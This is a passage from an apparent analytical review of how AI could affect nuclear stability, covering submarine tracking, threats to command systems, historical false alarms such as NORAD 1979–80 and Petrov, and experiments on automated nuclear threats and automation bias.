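Other sensors are limited by the size of the ocean. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a magnetic sensor that could reliably detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, far beyond the range of conventional ones. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within range of Russia. Scanning that area once a day would take about 10,000 aerial drones flying continuously, or 100,000 underwater ones. Radar satellites might detect the surface waves from a fast, shallow submarine, but a slow one at a depth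 of 100 metres makes no waves they could detect.

A September 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, goes further, suggesting that AI could direct the search for submarines and that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that a Chinese team is aiming for a self-learning network that would scan the ocean in real time. AI could coordinate thousands of drones and buoys better than human operators can, but the country using them would still have to build them, keep them powered and protect them from an enemy who can jam them, sink them or fool them with decoys.

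Geography makes some fleets easier to find than others. American submarines have direct access to the open ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are noisier and leave from ports near US allies, so they tend to stay in defended waters close to home, known as bastions. The main threat to them is American attack submarines, whose number fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick expects sensors and underwater drones to help the defender more than the attacker, since a navy can install and maintain them far more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's.

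### Conventional strikes and cyberattacks

An attacker that knows where a nuclear weapon is may be able to destroy it with a non-nuclear one. AI can help a missile recognise its target on arrival, or let a group of drones divide targets among themselves without a radio link to an operator. Ukrainian drones have already hit Russian bomber bases and a missile-warning radar. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe specialists' worry that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even after losing part of its nuclear force. The victim could also decide it had to respond before losing the rest.

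Conventional weapons are still not very effective against missile silos, which are built to withstand nearby nuclear explosions. Fetter and Sankaran think that quantum navigation, perhaps 10 to 20 years away, could make missiles accurate enough to destroy silos with very small nuclear warheads and perhaps with conventional ones. An attack on American silos might then kill 10,000 to 40,000 people instead of 1 to 7 million. A leader might be more willing to consider such an attack, although the enemy's submarines could still destroy cities in retaliation.

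A cyberattack on command links could in theory stop submarines, bombers and land-based missiles all at once by cutting them off from the leader who gives the orders. AI could help attackers search software for flaws and write the code to exploit them. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered one such flaw, an electronic back door through which an intruder could have sent launch orders to American submarines.

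An attacker can't rehearse a cyberattack on the real system, so it would not know whether the attack worked until it was launched, and a flaw it had used once would probably be gone the next time. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, hoping to disrupt Ukrainian command, but Ukraine's forces still defended the country effectively. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that cyber weapons would add little to the temptation to strike first, though a state that had already decided to strike might use them.

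A state that finds an intruder in its command network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing for sabotage, because the two can look the same from inside the network.

### When a conventional attack hits a nuclear system

Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten sensors and command links used for both nuclear and conventional operations, and that attacks on these systems could start a nuclear war neither side intended.

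Suppose that China and the United States are fighting over Taiwan, and that an American early-warning satellite is helping missile defences shoot down Chinese regional missiles. China has a good conventional reason to disable the satellite. The same satellite would also give Washington its first notice of a nuclear attack. Acton identifies three kinds of pressure that could follow:

- *Misinterpreted warning.* American officials may think that China is blinding them before a nuclear attack.
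- *The damage-limitation window.* Even if they believe the attack was conventional, they may fear that further losses would leave them unable to limit the damage from a nuclear attack later in the war. They then have a reason to escalate before that ability disappears.
- *Crisis instability.* They may fear for the survival of their nuclear forces or command system, and consider using the weapons first.

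Chinese leaders could misread American actions in the same way. If US forces bombed Chinese missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, they might think the US had begun a campaign to disarm China. American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines could also come across the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles.

AI could make such attacks more frequent and harder to stop in time. SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both nuclear and conventional forces. Software that ranks targets by their effect on a conventional battle would put an early-warning satellite near the top of its list unless it had been programmed to account for the satellite's nuclear role. Programmers could instead have the software flag every target with a nuclear role and require a senior officer's approval. Replacing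 a few large satellites with hundreds of small ones would also help, because a state that lost one could still detect missile launches.

### The dispute over survivability

Scholars disagree about how vulnerable nuclear forces will become. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. They recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller warns that new sensors and big-data analysis may expose mobile missiles and submarines, but she thinks nuclear states may be able to manage the problem.

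Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, defends the older view that rich, technologically advanced states can keep enough weapons safe however hard their rivals try to find them. (MAD, or mutual assured destruction, means that each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.) He argues that only a few weapons need to survive, because tens or the low hundreds could do damage that might destroy a society. An attacker would therefore have to find nearly all of them, and decoys cost less than satellites. The article introduces a set of studies whose overall finding is that American prospects for limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining".

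Those studies include work by Fetter and Sankaran and by Stefanick, so their agreement with Glaser is not independent support. Sanchez reached a similar conclusion about submarines in a separate article, and MacDonald had reached one about mobile missiles in 2021.

The technical studies deal less well with the possibility that one state gains a large lead in AI. Stefanick's forecast for the next 20 years assumes that rivals' technology will improve roughly in parallel. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a state with a large lead might become able to disarm its rivals. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he suggests that AI-assisted research could help it design and field the necessary weapons. If that happened, a rival might not have time to respond, and estimates based on the past pace of military engineering would be of little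 use.

This is a serious objection to confident forecasts, but it doesn't show that disarming strikes are coming. AI can speed up design more easily than the manufacture of 100,000 underwater drones, and it can't make a quiet submarine louder. Many of the countermeasures are also old and cheap, so even a state far behind in AI could use them. For now, the evidence favours Glaser's view on large arsenals, more strongly for submarines in the open ocean than for trucks on land.

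### Why smaller arsenals are more exposed

The same tracking system threatens a small arsenal far more than a large one. Suppose an attacker has to see, recognise, track and hit each launcher, and these four steps succeed or fail independently. If each step works 95% of the time, the attacker destroys about 81% of the launchers. At 99%, it destroys about 96%.

| Launchers | Survivors if each step works 95% of the time | Survivors if each step works 99% of the time | Chance of destroying them all at 99% |
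|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 2 | 0 or 1 | 67% |
| 100 | About 19 | About 4 | 2% |
| 300 | About 56 | About 12 | Almost none |

Real failures would be correlated, because a disguise that fools the software once will probably fool it every time. An attack could therefore go much better or much worse than these averages. That uncertainty should deter an attacker, but it will not reassure a government with only ten launchers.

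An arsenal's security depends on its variety as well as its size. A state with silos, mobile launchers and submarines forces an attacker to solve several different problems at once. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to stay relatively secure, and name India, Pakistan and North Korea among the states with smaller and less varied forces. Even against these smaller forces, an attacker would need many accurate weapons as well as good tracking.

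### Believing in a weakness that isn't there

Leaders act on what they believe about their weapons, and these beliefs are hard to check. A state can't tell whether its rival has secretly learned to follow its submarines. The rival can't easily prove that it hasn't, and would rarely want to. Fetter and Sankaran warn that leaders who believe an enemy has compromised their command system may take highly destabilising countermeasures, even if the belief is false. An enemy could exploit this by disabling one system as a demonstration and bluffing that it can disable the rest.

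The attacker can be wrong too. A commander who believed the Air Force program's reported 90% success rate might expect to miss 10 of 100 launchers, but at the true rate of 25% he would miss 75. Peacetime tests might not correct the mistake, because the other side has good reason to save its best decoys and disguises for a war.

In the first-strike model, each state's threshold for attacking depends on how well it believes submarines can be tracked. If a state overrates its own tracking, its threshold falls as far as it would if the tracking worked. If its rival also overrates that tracking, the rival's fear of attack rises just as much. But the submarines that the state failed to track would survive a first strike and retaliate. Publishing evidence that submarines remain hidden could therefore reduce the danger, if the other government believes it.

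### More weapons, higher alert, delegated authority

A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike can build more of them. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous, is probably one reason for China's build-up. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close perceived gaps in deterrence. More launchers make a disarming strike harder, as the table shows. But a rival can't be sure that the new missiles are only for retaliation, and may build more of its own.

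Raising the alert level is quicker. Trinkunas and Lin expect that threatened states might adopt launch on warning, rely more on nuclear weapons or lower their threshold for using them. In the first-strike model, launch on warning works because tracking the threatened state's missiles gains the attacker little if they will have left before its warheads arrive. The attacker's loss from striking first then rises back towards 80. However, launch on warning also increases the risk of launching on a false alarm.

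Governments that worry more about losing their command links than losing their missiles can authorize commanders in advance to launch, so that an attack on the capital or its communications would not prevent retaliation. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government has been destroyed. A captain safe at sea can take days to find out what has happened before opening the letter. A mobile missile commander who has lost contact with the capital and believes enemy drones are closing in may have only minutes to decide whether the war has gone nuclear or the radio has failed.

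## History: false alarms and automated systems that failed

Several times, officers have had only minutes to decide whether a warning meant an attack or a fault. In the debate over AI, people who want better warning software cite these cases because crude equipment raised the alarms, while skeptics note that people dismissed them. None of the cases involved machine learning, but they show how people treat a machine's warning when they have little time to check it.

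### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The attack was a simulation for testing software, and it had somehow entered the live warning system.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's operators could not tell at first that the attack was false, and began the procedures for a mass raid. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and radars, and within a minute officers there noticed something was wrong. The NORAD screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, yet the radars were working normally and detected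 none. According to Brown, a conference of senior officers established in less than six minutes that the alarm was false. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, eight minutes passed between the first test data and NORAD's own assessment.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the President's emergency command aircraft, without the President on board. Brown wrote that nobody ordered the nuclear forces to a higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

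Newspapers blamed the false alarm on someone loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had "inexplicably" sent its data to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had been refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO.

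### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later, NORAD sent out false warnings again. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a reconstruction by the nuclear weapons researcher Pavel Podvig (2023), compares the declassified accounts of 3 June, which differ on several details. The table uses Podvig's timings, in US Eastern time.

| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
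|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen had cleared | Crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37–2:40 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based ones that had already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer called a first-level conference; NORAD judged the data false |
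| 2:49–2:51 | | The duty officer called in more senior people; an airborne command post took off in the Pacific |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ended, and SAC then ended its alert |

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater explain that officers disbelieved the screens within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks.

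The fault was in a device that packaged NORAD's results into messages. The sensors and the computers that analysed their data had worked correctly. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip costing about 46 cents began replacing some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen showed no attack because it received its data by another route, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

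Even this explanation has gaps. Podvig points out that stray twos can't account for the 9,000 missiles that appeared for a few seconds at one command post on 28 May, or for the 6 that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. Engineers later couldn't get the suspect chip to fail again.

The 6 June alarm came while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault. Technicians had added software to catch a repeat, but it missed this one, and SAC bomber crews started their engines a second time. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the incidents had left him with even less confidence in the computers and called the situation "very serious". NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and installed a screen showing what it sent out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with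 direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

The best-known story from these years comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary. In his account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack, then called again to say that it involved 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when the aide called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed the call on 9 November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because that day's alarm began at 2:25 a.m. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski nearly woke the President over data that NORAD had been calling false almost from the start.

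### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A Soviet satellite had reported the launch of an American missile, and reports of four more followed. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that he decided within minutes, then waited about 20 more before he could be sure that no missile had arrived.

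*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) concludes that sunlight reflected from high clouds over Montana probably caused the false alarm. The satellite's designers had it watch the American missile fields at a grazing angle to prevent such alarms, because the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. Near the equinox, however, this angle allowed the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite to line up, so that high clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite. The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite that watched from a different direction.

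Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the warning system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, and the military had put the system into service before it was fully ready.

Petrov was right, but his reasoning would not have exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when screens showed the hundreds or thousands of missiles he would have expected in a real war. American officers rejected those alarms because their sensors had detected no missiles, but in Petrov's case a sensor had raised the alarm.

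The popular claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed this one. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not in response to a satellite warning. Still, nobody knows how the Soviet leadership would have reacted if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Petrov believed that investigators later tried to make him the scapegoat for the equipment's faults.

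### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says the rocket's altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the Nuclear Museum says the message never reached the radar crews, probably because of a bureaucratic error.

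This time the sensor worked and the object was real, but the operators had not received the written notice of the rocket launch. The alarm reached President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the device he would use to order a nuclear launch. It ended once the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. The rocket came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

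Specialists on Russian forces dispute a former CIA official's claim that this was the most dangerous moment of the missile age. In BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), Podvig gives the incident "three out of 10" for seriousness and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, said there had been no danger at all. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) finds that officials in Moscow quickly saw the mistake. Relations between Russia and the United States were fairly good in 1995, and a single missile made no sense as an opening attack. During a crisis, officials could have interpreted the same radar track quite differently.

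### RYaN, a machine for estimating intent

The closest precedent for software that infers an enemy's intentions is RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB head Yuri Andropov told his officers that their main objective was now "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war".

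KGB stations abroad received lists of signs of a coming attack. In London these included lights burning late in government offices, the number of cars parked outside ministries, and blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later said he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow treated the reports as evidence.

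The KGB also had a computer model. According to a secret 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, it combined some 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB analysts considered 60 percent safe and 40 percent critical, and by 1984 the model's figure was 45 percent.

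The figure measured relative strength and did not directly show whether anyone in Washington meant to attack. Soviet leaders connected the two because they believed that weakness invites a surprise attack, as they thought it had in 1941. If that theory was wrong, better data and more computing power would have made the figure more precise without making it a better warning of attack. The KGB also could not check the model against outcomes. No attack came, but that might have had nothing to do with the model's accuracy. A modern language model can process far more material than a KGB station could, but it would have the same problem if its users had told it which signs to look for.

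The question of whether RYaN brought the world close to war centers on November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces flew extra intelligence missions and raised the readiness of air units in East Germany and Poland. According to Gordievsky, Moscow also sent KGB stations an urgent telegram falsely reporting an alert at American bases.

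An American intelligence estimate concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. The 1990 board disagreed, and concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" (quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). Soviet documents released by the National Security Archive show that senior figures in intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". The historian Simon Miles argues that there was no war scare, and that RYaN was barely working in 1983.

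There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid, but much weaker evidence that they were close to acting on that fear. No known document connects the model's output with an order to Soviet forces in November 1983. RYaN is therefore a poor example of software nearly causing a war. It better illustrates how an organisation can collect signs of something it already fears and produce a number that reflects that fear.

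### Vincennes and Patriot

In two cases involving conventional weapons, people working with automated systems killed people by mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that a fighter was descending towards them. He fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board.

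The US Navy's investigators compared the crew's reports with the system's recordings and found that Aegis had worked as designed. They blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack interpret the data as showing one. The screens also made it harder to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, because they gave altitude as a number and an operator had to compare readings. One operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft's code. The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate nearby, was following the same airliner and judged that it was not a threat.

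During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft after the system falsely identified incoming missiles. The Patriot system classifies targets by their speed and path, then recommends or carries out an attack. On 23 March, a Patriot unit in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile aimed at the unit's radar. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the unit had no link to the wider air picture. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another false missile track led a Patriot unit to shoot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

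A Defense Science Board review found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that the system was largely automatic because its designers had expected heavy missile attacks. The war brought nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Software that mistook only 1 flight in 4,500 for a missile would therefore report about as many false missiles as real ones, and the Patriot crews had no second sensor to check against. Most alarms of a nuclear attack in quiet times are also false because real attacks are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

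### Did a human in the loop save the day?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the electronics had failed in June 1980 but "the human part correctly evaluated" the error. Brown had said much the same in 1979. There is much truth in this, since no official launched anything, and an automatic system that acted on NORAD's display alone could have started a war.

But people also prolonged the alarm. By 2:49 on 3 June, every command post believed the data were false, yet the duty officer then moved the conference up a level. Hart and Goldwater say he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous. The higher-level conference triggered its own checklist, which led a command aircraft to take off in the Pacific even though nobody believed there was an attack. On 6 June, SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference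 ended.

A simple program at SAC that compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data would also have rejected these alarms, and faster. The people succeeded largely because the system gave them a second, independent source. Podvig asks what would happen if the screen showed a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of random numbers. In 1980, absurd totals that changed every few minutes helped officers see the fault, but a coherent, mistaken assessment would give them no such help. Calling NORAD would not resolve their doubts if NORAD didn't know how the software had produced the assessment.

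The crew of the *Vincennes*, already in a battle, disregarded correct readings, so having independent data was not enough. Petrov had no second source in the first minutes, but he knew how his equipment might fail. The Patriot crews had no second source and no reason to doubt the first. A rule that a person must approve each launch ignores these differences, even though the person was a safeguard in some of these cases and made the fatal mistake in another.

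Readiness to disbelieve a machine is also risky. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause officers to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data. No one knows whether the officers who correctly dismissed these alarms would have recognised a real one.

### What the near misses can't show

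Hart and Goldwater found that from January 1979 to June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four led to a conference with more senior officials, and none led to the highest-level conference, which would have included the President. Low-level false alarms were routine, and staff were well practised at dismissing them.

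These counts don't show how likely a false alarm is to lead to war. Even if the alarms of 9 November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995 were independent and carried the same risk, five safe outcomes would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to about 45% per alarm. The alarms also occurred in different circumstances. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

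The list also could not include an alarm that ended in nuclear war, because nobody would be compiling near misses after such a war. Historians would find only crises that people survived, however large the risk had been.

The public record of US false alarms is incomplete. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, and could only estimate that they occurred two or three times a year. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes a seven-minute conference over a computer error that is missing from the usual lists. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) gives new details of a false alarm in October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon and left Odom wondering how to spend his "remaining four or five minutes". The Department of Defense's *False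 Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo on that year's alarms, was for years public only in redacted form, until an appeals panel declassified it in January 2025. In September 1985, GAO told Congress that NORAD's false reports had still not stopped.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from American files, with some Soviet and Russian testimony. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have published nothing comparable about their false alarms.

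## Experiments on people: automated threats and trust in machines

Each near miss happened once, so nobody can know how it would have ended with different software or different officers. In an experiment, researchers can give similar groups of people the same hypothetical crisis, change one detail between groups, and compare their choices. The experiments most relevant to AI and nuclear risk test how people react when a rival puts a machine in charge of a nuclear threat, and how much they trust a machine on their own side.

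### Giving up control to be believed

A nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling described two ways to make such a threat more believable. One is commitment, which means giving up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can still swerve to avoid a crash.

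Schelling's other answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose to start a nuclear war can still take steps, such as raising its alert level, that make one more likely to start by accident or loss of control. A rival that considers a nuclear strike 20 times as bad as giving way should then give way once it puts the chance of a strike above 5%.

Automating a nuclear threat could deter an enemy or lead to war. A computer programmed to launch when a rival crosses a line does not weigh the consequences, and it may also malfunction. An essay on the defence website War on the Rocks recalls Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that would respond automatically, leaving an enemy less reason to test whether its owner would carry out the threat. But the enemy has to know about the box, believe that it is switched on and still have time to stop. If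 both sides automate their threats, neither can back down to avoid war.

### The Estonia experiments

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of *Out of the Loop Again*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

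Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the threat under Putin's control.

| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO intervened | Support for British use of missiles or aircraft | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
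| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament (MPs), 2024 | About 39% for both threats | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The first version of the text stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the two later studies because a real system might allow a person to override it. Even without that sentence, the public still found the automated threat more believable.

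The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they thought it no more likely to end in a nuclear strike or cause an accident, so neither of Schelling's mechanisms accounts for their reluctance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought that backing down from an unprecedented threat would be easier to justify to voters. The design may also have contributed, because each MP read both versions, and seeing two options side by side can change how people judge them, as Slovic and Lin found with nuclear strikes. The nine-point difference also amounts to only 10 or 11 of the 117 MPs.

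Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automated threats to backfire in the long run by making the public more fearful of Russia and more supportive of military spending and Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant difference between the two threats on any of these measures. Fear of Russia was already high with either threat, which left little room for it to rise.

### A threat that works may still be unsafe

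In the first public sample, 42% to 47% of people supported defying the threat, depending on the version. An automated threat could therefore succeed more often and still be far more dangerous when it failed.

Suppose, for illustration, that automation cuts the chance of NATO intervening from 47% to 42%, and that if NATO intervened, Putin would carry out his threat 5% of the time while the machine always would. Multiplying the chance of intervention by the chance of a launch if NATO intervenes gives a chance of nuclear use of about 2% with Putin in control and 42% with the machine. To be no more dangerous than Putin, the machine would have to reduce the chance of intervention to about 2%, even without counting the risk of a launch caused by a false alarm.

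A leader who expects the other side to back down might take that gamble. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous and warn, based on their results, that states may be tempted to build them.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) distinguishes the Estonian scenario from systems meant to guarantee retaliation. One such system, the Soviet Perimeter or "Dead Hand", could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership had been killed. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposed an American system for that defensive purpose, and argued that hypersonic missiles, which might arrive within six minutes, and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond.

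They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, but many Americans might die before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders to make them feel equally exposed and agree to arms control. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved and order the launch.

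In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) proposed two modes for the system. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the software in manual mode would remind the president of the choice made for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice itself. A president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary, much as Schelling's driver shows the other driver that his steering wheel is gone.

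Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president facing an attack would be learning on the job. Thinking through the options in peacetime, as they propose, would help even if the automatic mode were never built.

The automatic mode is much harder to defend. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) noted its similarities to the Soviet system, and *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Faster software would not help against stealthy missiles that escape detection. American submarines at sea can already retaliate after a surprise attack without anyone having to act within six minutes.

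False alarms are the most serious objection. Lowther and McGiffin, who concede that AI is "no panacea", would require several differently designed algorithms to agree on each assessment, and would call in a person if the algorithms disagreed. This would catch some errors, but not those that the algorithms share. Even a response that a president had carefully chosen for 1,400 incoming missiles would be wrong if the warning came from test data, like the data that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979.

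### Who follows a machine's bad advice?

Far more people favour using AI to advise than using it to launch weapons. The safety of such advice depends on whether people can tell when to reject it. Erskine and Miller think people defer to fluent systems partly because they wrongly believe the systems have understanding and judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024) examine accidents involving Tesla drivers, airline crews and air-defence units, and warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. People can also show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is right. The crew of the *Vincennes* ignored correct readings from their combat system.

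In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, trusted AI too little or too much. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the best informed.

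For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include the roughly half of rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

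Military training may explain the gap, but the study did not assign anyone to training at random. The cadets all attended an American academy, were more often men, knew more about AI, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The public did barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it.

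The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that under-trust was far more common than over-trust. That rejection rate is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a person's first answer, and keeping an answer that the AI supports is not a sign of distrust. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them. That makes about 1,580 rounds with advice in total, close to the 1,592 that the study analysed.

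The cadets responded more to how confident the researchers made the adviser sound than to whether it was human. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The comparison group changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%), although Horowitz and Kahn's full sample did respond to the description.

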